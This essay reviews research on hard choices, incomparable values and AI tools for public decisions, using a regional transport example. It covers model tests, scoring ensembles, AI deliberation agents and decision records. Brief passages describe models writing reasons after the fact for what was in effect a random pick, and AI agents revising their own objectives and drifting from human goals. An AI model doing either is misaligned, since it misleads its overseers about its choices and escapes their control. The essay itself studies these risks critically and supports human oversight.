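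Loss of trust is the weakest of the three harms. The argument for it starts from Sartre's student, who had to choose between going to war and staying with his mother. If he had found the choice easy, people would have suspected that something was wrong with him, and they may feel the same about a machine that never finds a choice hard. But people don't distrust spreadsheets for that reason, and Wang concedes that they have long used software with the same limitation. That leaves the smaller point that AI agents take on broader tasks with less supervision.

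Developers often train AI systems on records of what people chose, but these records are unreliable evidence of whether a choice had a single best answer. Someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona for a holiday may prefer Lisbon, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have found the choice hard and deliberated until a preference emerged. The record looks the same in each case. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) raises a similar problem with the comparisons used to align AI systems, because the people who supply them generally have to pick a side and can't answer that the options are incomparable.

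Wang argues that adding an "incommensurable" button to the survey wouldn't solve this, because respondents would need training to tell incommensurability from indifference and uncertainty, and a small panel of trained experts wouldn't represent the public. That seems too pessimistic. A survey could apply the small improvement test in ordinary words by asking people whether they would choose the road if it earned slightly more. Someone who says no isn't exactly indifferent, so the question separates ties from both hard choices and ignorance.

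People may also stop thinking about what they value once a system gives them a clear answer. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) cites the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen's account of American law school rankings. Before the rankings became dominant, applicants typically read about each school's mission, visited campuses and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards they could look up which school was "best". A council told that option B is recommended may likewise skip working out what it values.

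### Can language models recognise a hard choice?

Wang accepts that language models can describe a choice as hard and explain why, but doubts that this amounts to facing a hard choice. A model asked about Lisbon and Barcelona predicts text in the role of a decision-maker, but has no holiday to plan or money to save. Wang adds that studies of models' decisions have either assumed a complete ranking or failed to separate hard choices from ties and uncertainty.

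Whether a model's warnings are right matters more to officials than whether the model really faces the choice. Warnings are useful if the model gives them for hard choices and not for easy ones. Experiments can test at least part of this.

In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants, and respondents could choose to flip a coin. Human participants chose the coin flip at a fairly even rate across the scenarios, but the models hardly ever chose it. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more often than the other models but still much less often than people. The models still rarely chose the undecided option when it was reworded, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information".

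The researchers then fine-tuned four open models on 3,960 decisions by 132 people. The models started to flip coins, but mostly in the wrong cases. More than 60 percent of their coin flips came where the person had made a choice, and they missed more than 75 percent of the cases in which the person had flipped. Even perfect imitation would not have shown that a model could recognize options that can't be compared on a single scale, because a person may also flip a coin between two patients who seem exactly equal.

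In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) tested newer models on questions with provable answers. For example, if someone ranks four items w, x, y and z from best to worst, the ranking doesn't show whether they would rather have w and z together or x and y together, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B almost always chose the bundle with the best single item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held 20. Their answers seldom mentioned that this choice relied on an assumption.

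In another task, the models had to work out whether a list of comparisons implied that one item ranked above another. Claude and Gemini often failed to report that two items were unranked, and some of their answers relied on improvised rules. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B instead stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a chain of comparisons connected them. Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as an answer helped Gemini spot the unanswerable questions, but it led Claude to choose it for questions that could be answered.

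These tests measure whether a model notices missing information, but a choice can be hard even when no information is missing. Still, a model that fills gaps in a person's stated ranking with its own rule may well do the same with gaps in a region's values.

Some models also report ambiguity where there is none. In *CLASH* (2025), a test built on high-stakes dilemmas, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.1 8B reasoned that waiting in an emergency room went against a character's core value, but then answered "Ambiguous" when the right answer was no. Other responses avoid the choice. *D2VBench* (2026), a test of everyday value dilemmas, examined 100 answers that matched none of the listed options. In 62 percent, the model redirected the decision to formal channels such as the police or the courts, and the rest were moral statements with too little practical detail. If a model advised the region to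 hold a public inquiry, officials could check whether it had recognised a hard choice by also asking it about the buses and the small road scheme (D), where the buses win on every criterion and no inquiry is needed.

A similar check could show what a model's inconsistent answers mean. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports that models sometimes choose by position, picking the first option or the second regardless of what the options are. Counting this behaviour as indifference makes a statistical model fit the AI models' other choices better. But a model might also choose by position when it faces a hard choice and has to pick one side. Researchers could improve the road by 2 million pounds and ask again. If the model still chooses by position between the road and the railway, yet reliably prefers the improved road to the original, it isn't treating the road and the railway as equal. The comparison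 with the original road is essential because Ajayi and colleagues' tests showed that models often fail to respond consistently to improvements.

This would answer part of Wang's claim that choice behaviour can't separate hard choices from ties and uncertainty. It would separate hard choices from ties, but not from uncertainty, because a model that didn't know which option was better would behave the same way.

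### Several scoring rules that have to agree

As a remedy, Wang proposes an ensemble, a group of scoring rules that each give the objectives slightly different weights. The system recommends an option only if every rule ranks it first. If the rules disagree, the system reports a hard choice. The idea comes from Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings, which they compare to the members of a jury.

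Suppose the region permits three sets of weights:

| Weights (economy, environment, social) | A: road | Improved road | B: railway | C: buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.40, 0.30 | 43.0 | 43.6 | 53.0 | 44.5 |
| One third each | 46.7 | 47.3 | 50.0 | 45.0 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 51.0 | 51.8 | 47.0 | 45.5 |

The railway wins in the top two rows and the road in the bottom row, so the system reports a hard choice. Raising the road's economy score by 2 points doesn't change the winner in any row, even though all three rules rank the improved road above the original. The ensemble therefore passes the small improvement test, which a single score can't pass.

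A large enough change in the road's earnings does settle the choice. The railway would win under all three rules if the road earned less than 80 million pounds a year, and the road would win under all three if it earned more than about 123 million. Between those figures, the system would keep reporting a hard choice.

The calculation looks like an ordinary test of how sensitive the result is to the weights. Wang distinguishes it from robust optimisation, in which analysts assume that one set of weights is correct but don't know which, whereas the ensemble's designers assume that no single set is correct. The software receives the same three rows of weights either way, so people must specify whether the weights express doubt about which set is correct or a hard choice.

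#### Who decides which weights are permitted?

If the designers left out the bottom row, the system would recommend the railway as a clear winner. If they permitted all positive weights, it would treat almost every choice as hard. It couldn't even rank the road above the policy with scores of 91, 0 and 0, because that policy would score higher if the economy got 95 percent of the weight and the environment got nearly all the rest.

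Wang says that the weights should reflect the range of permissible trade-offs but gives no procedure for finding that range. This omission matters politically because whoever sets the range also decides when the system consults elected officials instead of presenting them with a single best option.

The ensemble also never selects the bus network, because no weighted sum can put it first. With these three sets of weights, the railway beats the buses in every row. If a fourth set of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 were added, the railway would no longer beat the buses in every row, but the road would come first in the new one. A system that looked only at the winners would therefore still describe the decision as a choice between a road and a railway.

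The region could fix this by having the system list every option that passes Sen's test of maximality. The buses would pass if the fourth set of weights were included. The region could also permit a different kind of rule, such as the geometric mean, because the members of a jury don't all have to use a weighted sum.

#### Do language models already contain a jury?

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) asked seven open-weight models to compare the same pairs of items many times. The answers sometimes formed cycles. When GPT-OSS 20B had to choose whom to sacrifice in a driving dilemma, it tended to pick a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. Random noise around a single ranking couldn't account for the pattern.

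The researchers then fitted a statistical model in which each answer follows one of several rankings. This model often predicted new comparisons better than a single ranking did. On the moral dilemmas, DeepSeek-R1 14B behaved as if it had almost five rankings, and Gemma 4 31B as if it had only one.

A model like DeepSeek resembles an ensemble that doesn't need all its members to agree before it answers. The user sees one answer and no sign that the next might be the opposite. Asking the same question many times would reveal the split, but a split doesn't prove that the choice is hard, because DeepSeek's answers also split on plain facts. Among 50 American cities, some of its rankings put Denver third by population, while its main ranking put it 41st.

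A public body should reject some rankings even if they fit the data. Chawla and colleagues also analysed human answers to the driving dilemmas. About 59 percent of the comparisons fitted a ranking that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 percent fitted one that protects doctors and executives at the expense of those groups. Statistics can show how common the second view is, but not whether a system that makes decisions for the public should take it into account.

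### What should a system do with a hard choice?

A system that identified hard choices perfectly would still need a way to handle them, which Wang calls the resolution problem. Resolving a hard choice means forming a preference through deliberation where there was none before. Tossing a coin doesn't resolve the choice, because it produces a decision but no preference. The three ways to proceed are to let a person decide, have the system pick at random, or have the system revise its own objectives.

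#### Asking a person

In a 2024 essay that Wang quotes, Ruth Chang argues that machines that share our values and choose for us should face hard choices too, and that when they do, they should stop and wait for human input. This fits Chang's wider view that it is never quite appropriate to choose arbitrarily between options that are on a par.

Wang objects that a self-driving car might meet many hard choices on one journey, and that handing each one to the driver would defeat the purpose of the car and create new dangers. The objection is convincing for cars and automated trading, but not for a region's transport policy. The region's planning tool could find the frontier every time and let the council choose from it, without detecting which choices are hard. Detecting hard choices matters more when a system handles thousands of cases, such as requests for road repairs, and officials have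 time to review only a few.

#### Picking at random

Random selection is quick, takes little effort and may be fairer. Wang thinks it is fine for choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona but often unfitting for a decision like the one Sartre's student faced. It also weakens accountability, because the outcome no longer follows from anything about the agent that made the choice. A council could still answer for a coin toss if it had announced the method beforehand. A language model that in effect picks at random and then writes a page of reasons for the winner is worse, because its readers don't know the choice was random.

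#### Letting the system revise its objectives

People sometimes resolve hard choices by changing what they care about. If Sartre's student had deliberated and decided to fight, he would have become a somewhat different person. Wang knows of no technology that lets an AI agent do the same. Some systems adjust their own reward functions, but they do so under higher-level rules that their designers wrote.

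It isn't clear that anyone should build such a system. The freedom to settle hard choices by changing its objectives could also let it drift away from human goals, and would make those goals harder to track. Wang notes a possible benefit, that an AI agent could be accountable for a choice it had truly resolved, but admits that most philosophers are sceptical about holding AI agents accountable at all, and leaves the question open. The case against building one seems clearer for public policy. If a system reasoned its way to giving carbon more weight and chose the railway, residents would lose 70 million pounds of yearly income because of a priority that no one they elected had adopted.

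#### Helping a person commit

AI systems can also help people choose while leaving the decision to them. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, examines this for choices between options that are on a par in Chang's sense. Someone who only wants to drift into an option can let a chatbot pick, as they might flip a coin. If they want to commit to an option, the conversation may prompt them to form a new reason themselves, or they may find one in the chatbot's text and make it their own. A person torn between medicine and philosophy might realise, for instance, that they want to become someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Just obeying the chatbot wouldn't count as commitment, because the person would have no reason of their own.

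According to Villiger, even an ideal AI system that draws correct conclusions from all the available data can't supply a ranking that the values themselves don't determine. On Chang's account this is almost true by definition, because if a better analysis of the existing values could show that the railway was better, the two options were never on a par.

AI can still reveal that a choice only seemed hard. Villiger notes that it can uncover options and outcomes that people have overlooked. For the region, it might find a cheaper way to avoid 70,000 tonnes, or a different route for the railway that earns far more. It makes sense to look for such possibilities before asking councillors to commit.

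Councillors who use a chatbot to find reasons should also check whether it treats the options evenly. If it gives five attractive reasons for the railway and one dull one for the road, it may influence which option they commit to without recommending anything. They could ask separately for the best case for each option, including the buses.

Commitments create a further problem for any system that learns from past choices. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If they commit to tennis, they will choose it again next time, as if they had always preferred it, but if they merely drift into tennis, they may play football next time, as if they were indifferent. A system trained on the council's decisions could likewise treat one hard-won vote for a railway as a standing preference for railways. The council can reduce that risk by recording both that it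 found the choice hard and the reason it adopted.

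## Who should set the trade-offs, and how can AI help them?

When a council records a choice as hard, every councillor may be torn, or each may be certain but disagree with the others. Councillors need to think more if they are torn, but they need a way to settle the matter if they disagree. Analysts often average the weights people give each value, which makes these two situations look the same.

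### Torn members and rival camps

Three hypothetical councils have 100 members each. On the divided council, half the members firmly give economy, environment and social benefit weights of 50, 20 and 30 percent, and the other half firmly choose 20, 50 and 30 percent. On the torn council, every member wavers between those two sets of weights. On the united council, every member is content with 35, 35 and 30 percent. If an analyst uses the midpoint for members who waver, all three councils have the same average weights, and the rail line (B) wins with 50 points, ahead of the road widening (A) with 47 and the bus network (C) with 45.

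Only the united council holds the view behind this result. The divided council needs a vote or a bargain, such as choosing the buses, which both camps rank second. Members of the torn council need time and reasons, and may still be torn afterwards.

Averaging can also favour one camp. On the divided council, the road camp would need 58 members before the average favoured the road, but only 51 to win a straight vote against the railway.

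Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, distinguish the task of finding a fair rule for trading one person's values against another's from that of learning how one person wants to reconcile their own values.

### Whose weights should count?

Elected officials have the clearest authority, because they debate in public and voters can remove them. Their main weakness is that they seldom state weights. *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice* (Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras, 2026) gives the example of the American Clean Air Act, which sets broad goals for pollution and health but leaves regulators at the EPA to balance them against economic costs. Regulators do much of this out of public view, and organised industries reach them more easily than poor residents do. Even when regulators have good reasons, outsiders often can't work out later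 what they were.

Experts understand the scales and can give consistent answers. *Beyond Predictions* (Vineis, Perelli and Tolomei, 2025) reports that multi-criteria methods typically rely on them for weights. But knowing a policy's effects doesn't give experts the authority to decide how much each effect matters. America's lung transplant committee could warn that giving distance more weight might mean more deaths, but medical training can't determine how many extra deaths are acceptable in exchange for shorter journeys.

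Surveys can reach far more people and count them equally. They can also show the whole spread of opinion, which an analyst should report instead of just the average. However, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) points out that polls cover only a few judgements, are sensitive to wording and give people no chance to discuss the question. A respondent may be asked to value a tonne of carbon dioxide without ever having thought about it before.

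Citizens' assemblies give a representative group time to hear evidence and argue. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) reports that people often regard the assemblies' recommendations as more legitimate than those of ordinary legislatures, but assemblies are slow, expensive and small. Tessler and colleagues cite the public consultations that reshaped American kidney allocation. These took 20 years to produce a widely praised formula with ten variables.

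The political scientist James Fishkin describes a trilemma between equality, mass participation and careful deliberation. A large vote provides equality and mass participation but not careful deliberation, while an assembly gives up mass participation.

The region can use more than one source. An assembly could propose floors and a range of acceptable weights, a survey could show whether the assembly had missed a common view, and experts could explain what each weight implies in pounds and tonnes. The council should still make the final choice, because residents can vote it out.

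Some people would give AI a share of the decision itself. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which more than 60 percent of respondents would approve of a system that gave AI 25 percent of the decision weight and politicians 75 percent. Respondents were more willing to involve AI in technical tasks, but preferred experts even there. Choosing between income and clean air isn't mainly a technical task, and public approval of using a model doesn't make the model's leanings the public's values.

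Using AI to help people see their choices is easier to justify than using it to set the trade-offs for them. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *Collective decisions for a planet under pressure* describes a planning tool that lets non-experts see on a map what nature would be lost to urban development. Participants reported more confidence in the decisions, which is encouraging, although people can also be confident in a bad decision.

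### What forced choices leave out

Once a region has decided whose weights to use, it has to measure them. Developers of AI systems often show people two options at a time, ask them to pick one, and fit weights that reproduce their choices. Flanigan and Si examine what this method misses when a person has several priorities. They focus mainly on rules that decide many cases, such as who receives a kidney.

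In their model, each priority ranks all the possible rules and has a weight. When the person compares two options, the model adds up the evidence for each side separately:

- evidence for the road = sum of (weight × the road's lead) over the priorities that favour the road
- evidence for the railway = sum of (weight × the railway's lead) over the priorities that favour the railway

If the total of the two sums is below a threshold, the person is indifferent. If the total is above the threshold but the two sums are nearly equal, the person is in conflict. Otherwise the person has a clear preference.

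If an official weights the region's criteria equally, with the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the evidence is 0.233 for the road and 0.267 for the railway. The total of 0.5 is large and the gap of 0.033 is small, so the official is in conflict. If the choice is instead between two railways, one of which earns a million pounds more while the other avoids 1,000 more tonnes, the evidence is only 0.003 on each side, so the official is indifferent. A single score would show the two options close together in both cases.

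The threshold for indifference needs to be chosen carefully. In one set of simulations, Flanigan and Si set it at 0.25. The buses are better than the small road scheme (D) on every criterion, but the total evidence is only 0.117, so at that threshold our official would count as indifferent between the two.

#### Fairness can leave no trace

Suppose a council has two new bus routes to give to a northern and a southern village, and an official wants each village to get one. The official can't say which village should get the first route without knowing where the second will go. If the second goes north, the official would want the first to go south, and vice versa. These possibilities cancel out, so the official's concern for fairness doesn't show up in the answers.

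Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this in every comparison, no method can recover its weight from such comparisons alone. If the official gives fairness 90 percent of the weight and a home village 10 percent, the answers reflect only the preference for the home village. A rule fitted to those answers then gives that village both routes. By the official's weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while giving each village one route would score 0.95.

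A system that learned from a council's votes on one project at a time could make the same mistake. Each vote might look reasonable on its own, even if together they put every bypass in the same neighbourhood.

#### Forced answers can mislead

Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision, such as going back and forth or saying the choice was difficult, in 20 existing interviews about kidney allocation. They found at least one sign in 18 of the interviews.

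They then simulated people who answered normally when they had a clear preference but used a shortcut when they were torn or indifferent. The learning system assumed that every answer was an ordinary preference with some noise. It had to recover weights on five features and use them to choose among five candidates. The losses below are shares of the range between the best and worst available choices:

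| Shortcut when undecided | Average loss | Loss in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Toss a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follow the most important priority that settles it | 1.1% | 17% |
| Pick the candidate most like oneself | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are reassuring, but the worst cases matter if the rule allocates organs. The estimated weights were also less accurate than the average losses suggest, with errors of 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. A council that published them as "what residents value" would misinform people even if most of the resulting choices were good.

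Letting simulated people answer "undecided" made the estimates of their weights much more accurate. With moderate indecision, the error after 100 questions was 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 2. It was 0.16 when they had to choose, even though they used no shortcuts, and 0.34 when the system discarded the questions they couldn't answer. An undecided answer helps because it shows that the priorities on the two sides are close in strength or that none of them is much affected.

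Asking people whether they were torn or indifferent added almost nothing. This partly answers Wang's worry that respondents would need training to tell the two apart. Estimating weights doesn't require this distinction, although a system meant to flag hard choices would still need it.

These results come from simulations in which the simulated people reported their indecision honestly. Real respondents might choose "undecided" to save effort. Forced answers without shortcuts also did better when indecision was very common.

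#### What to ask as well

Flanigan and Si suggest that a learning system should first ask people to describe in words how the rule should and shouldn't behave. It should then ask for the reasons behind their comparisons, add any new priorities that come up, and reinterpret the earlier answers. People could inspect and correct the resulting list. A language model could help with the conversation, but the priorities and weights would stay outside the model, where people can read them.

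When fairness cancels out, the questions have to change. The official with two bus routes could easily answer if asked to choose between giving each village one route and giving one village both.

### AI systems that represent people

The best-known early system for combining views is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in 2024. Participants wrote down their opinions, and a language model drafted group statements. A second model predicted how each participant would rank the drafts, and a voting formula picked the winner. Participants then criticised the statement and voted on revised versions. More than 56 percent preferred the AI statements, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), and Tessler and colleagues report that the groups ended up less divided.

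*The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) objects that participants ranked statements instead of deliberating with one another, so the study doesn't show whether they took in each other's perspectives. An agreed statement can also leave a trade-off unresolved. Both camps on the divided council could sign a statement that the region should grow its economy and protect the climate, but they would still have to decide what to build.

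#### Agents that bargain over a budget

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026) describes AI agents that each interview a person and then argue for that person's views in a group discussion, while a separate model drafts the policy. When the agents discussed open-ended policies on behalf of simulated people, they agreed so readily that every discussion ended at the earliest possible round. The researchers therefore had the agents divide a budget among four priorities instead, so that more for one meant less for another.

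In the main study, 746 people took part in three processes, each on a different AI safety topic. In one, they spoke for themselves in a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent spoke for them, and in the third, they gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when people spoke for themselves, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single system.

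Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68 percent of the gap in satisfaction between the single system and direct discussion, and 82 percent of the gap in perceived fairness. The satisfaction figure comes from a separate questionnaire, and on the 10-point scale the agents closed only a little over half the gap.

None of the participants deliberated with other people. When the researchers asked them to compare agents with a discussion among humans, opinions split evenly. Direct discussion changed people's own budgets by 15.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.9 with agents. If deliberation is partly meant to let people change their minds, sending a representative in their place removes some of the benefit.

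A second experiment, with 5,947 discussions among agents for simulated people, tested what gives an agent influence. The researchers measured how close the final budget came to the one each person wanted:

similarity = 100 − half the sum of the differences between the two budgets.

If someone wanted shares of 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent and the group chose 25 percent for each, the differences would add up to 40 and the similarity would be 80.

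People got budgets closer to their own when they told their agents to write longer messages, cooperate less or state their preferences in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or ran on Claude Opus 5, and less if they ran on Mistral Large. These differences have nothing to do with the merits of anyone's view. Giving people equal numbers of agents therefore doesn't guarantee them equal influence. A public body would at least have to give everyone the same model, rotate the speaking order and limit the length of messages.

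#### Whose view does the agent express?

Agents can also replace a person's view with the model's own. Low and colleagues ran Habermolt, a public platform where agents join discussions on their users' behalf, write candidate statements and rank them. When they analysed it, the platform had 159 agents and 140 discussions. Opinions that agents wrote from memory were more alike than those written after an interview with the user on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from memory began with the same phrase. Longer user profiles didn't make the opinions more distinctive. Only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Even so, a council would be wise to interview people about the specific decision.

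Low and colleagues also compared ten ways of producing a group statement. No method was best at both representing the participants and being specific enough for a policymaker to use.

*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) reports evidence that AI summaries systematically under-represent minority views and depend on the order of the contributions. The Habermas Machine, by contrast, gave minorities more weight than their share of the group after participants wrote their critiques. A region that uses AI to summarise a consultation could run the check in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), which asks contributors whether they hold a minority opinion and compares how well the summary covers those who do and those who don't.

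Accurate coverage may still not be enough. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 people in groups of three seniors and one junior. In one version, an AI system reworded and posted the junior's private messages to hide who had written them. The seniors discounted the messages because they seemed to come from a machine, and the juniors felt ignored.

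### Choosing a rule for the compromise

When a system knows what each group wants, it still needs a rule to combine those wishes. Vineis and colleagues built a framework that lets users compare several. One model predicts the outcomes of each action, and others predict how much each group of stakeholders would like each outcome, from 0 to 1. For each group and action, the system calculates

expected satisfaction = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome × satisfaction with it).

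A compromise function then turns the groups' figures into a choice. To see the effect in the region, suppose three groups each care about one criterion, and their satisfaction equals the score in that column. Four of the functions, in simple versions for a short list, give these results:

| Compromise function | What it maximises | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The sum of satisfaction | B: rail line |
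| Maximin | The satisfaction of the least satisfied group | C: bus network |
| Nash bargaining, with zero as the result of no deal | The product of satisfaction | C: bus network |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, with the same starting point | The smallest share any group gets of its best possible result | C: bus network |

Vineis and colleagues tested the framework on loans, with a bank, an applicant and a regulator as stakeholders, and on a health programme for infants. Strategies that served a single aim did well on accuracy but worse on fairness. Better predictions didn't clearly change how the compromise functions compared. But the researchers invented the stakeholders' preferences and added random noise, so the tests show how the software behaves, not what borrowers or parents would accept.

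The framework also chooses among the compromise functions by scoring each one on several measures, such as accuracy and fairness, and adding the scores with weights. This choice depends on weights again, although the compromise functions were supposed to replace them. Each measure is scaled from the worst strategy to the best, the kind of scale that let the small road scheme change the winner in the region's weighted sum.

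Hofweber and colleagues propose a system for regulators in which each group of stakeholders has its own AI agent and a publicly named voting rule combines their preferences. A regulator who rejected the system's recommendation would have to explain why. If facts or values changed, the system could rerun the calculation and flag regulations that need review. Nobody has built such a system for regulation.

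Hofweber and colleagues give the example of deciding where to put several polluting power plants. Under majority voting, most people would vote to put them all in someone else's neighbourhood. They suggest that giving more influence to those who would suffer most might prevent this.

Suppose there are ten plants and ten neighbourhoods of 1,000 people, and each plant does one unit of harm to everyone in its neighbourhood. Putting all ten plants in one neighbourhood spares 9,000 people one unit each, while spreading them out spares 1,000 people nine units each. If each person's vote is weighted by the harm they would be spared, the two options tie at 9,000. Spreading the plants out wins only if harm rises faster than the number of plants, or if the rule gives extra weight to people who are badly off.

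This is a good argument for naming the rule, because people can test it on such cases before they adopt it. It doesn't settle who should choose the rule, and by Arrow's theorem no voting rule will satisfy every reasonable demand. Naming the rule also doesn't make the rest of the system transparent, since each agent still has to model its group's preferences correctly.

### When should nobody add up the answers?

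Mushkani (2026), in *The urban right to AI*, a doctoral thesis from Montréal, argues that cities shouldn't assume they may combine people's judgements. A city should first specify when aggregation is allowed, when it is forbidden and what procedure has to come before it. Otherwise, an average can hide harm to a minority, and departments can then pass that average on to one another as if it were a fact.

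The argument is based on studies of how residents judge streets. Residents agreed more about some visible qualities than about social ones such as inclusivity. Discussion brought them closer on some criteria, but they still disagreed on others.

Mushkani also adjusted an image generator to residents' preferences and asked residents to compare its pictures of public spaces with those of the original model. Of 2,100 judgements, 700 favoured the adjusted model, 300 favoured the original and 1,100 were neutral. A developer who dropped the neutral answers could report a 70 percent success rate, although only a third of all judgements favoured the adjusted model.

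Some neutral answers came from pairs of pictures that looked very similar. But on inclusivity and diversity, many answers were neutral even when the pictures were clear and different. Mushkani thinks a city should respond by holding discussions, gathering more evidence or limiting what it uses the system for.

In practice, a city would keep a public *value register* that lists the criteria people agree on enough to use as benchmarks and, separately, those that remain contested. A *disagreement log* would record who disagrees, why, and how that affects the decision. Standing groups of residents and officials could recommend pausing a system that reduced contested values to one score.

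People in the region might agree on how to count tonnes of carbon dioxide but not on what fair access to work means. The council could then report one carbon figure but show access separately for disabled people, night workers and remote villages.

Mushkani's approach still requires somebody to decide how much agreement is enough for a benchmark, and a group that benefits from the current situation can keep a criterion contested. If the region argues about access for ten years, it has in effect chosen to build nothing. The rule on aggregation therefore needs a deadline and a fallback, such as a public vote by the council with the disagreement log attached. With those additions, the approach suits decisions in which an average would hide a serious loss to an identifiable group. For routine decisions with small and scattered effects, keeping the register up to date would probably be more work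 than it is worth.

### What should a decision record contain?

An outsider can contest a trade-off only if the council has written it down. *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) describes a study in which participants see a final page with the vote, the outcome and a short justification. The losing side can learn what happened from that page, but can't check whether another reasonable method would have reached a different result.

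Suppose the region chooses the railway after setting a floor of 15 points on every criterion. Its record could look like this:

| Entry | What the region would write |
|---|---|
| Criteria left out | Building cost, noise and lost trade on the high street, with the reason for each omission |
| Weights or floors | A floor of 15 points, which removed the road; the names of those who proposed and approved it, and the dates |
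| Other winners | The road at 250 pounds a tonne in a money total; the buses with a floor of 30 points |
| The trade-off and the reason | 30 million pounds a year less than the buses, for 40,000 more tonnes avoided and 500 more households connected, because the region would otherwise exceed a legal limit on emissions |
| Part played by AI | The model and version, the prompts, the figures and options it supplied, how often staff ran it, and what they changed |
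| Remaining disagreement | The groups that objected, and their reasons |
| Grounds for review | Evidence that would reopen the decision, and the office that has to respond |

As in any comparison of methods, the analysts should choose the methods behind the list of other winners before they see the results.

The entry on AI should describe what the system did rather than rely on the system's own explanation, which Hofweber and colleagues warn may be constructed after the fact. A log can record, for example, that staff asked for a recommendation five times and kept the fifth. The log is useful only if the council's contract also lets independent reviewers inspect the system. Mushkani would forbid cities from buying systems without that right.

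Figures that didn't come from AI need sources too. In *EJAI* (2026), a study of disputes over data centres, some participants checked the AI system's claims against documents but scrutinised the numbers on a map less closely. Participants also noticed missing evidence, such as water use at particular sites, and many made their recommendations conditional on further study or safeguards. The region's record should state such conditions, so that a new estimate of the railway's emissions savings can trigger a review.

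With this record, a driver who suspects that the council set the floor to rule out the road can check from the dates whether the floor came before the scores. A bus campaigner can ask why the floor was 15 points rather than 30, and whether the legal limit required a railway.
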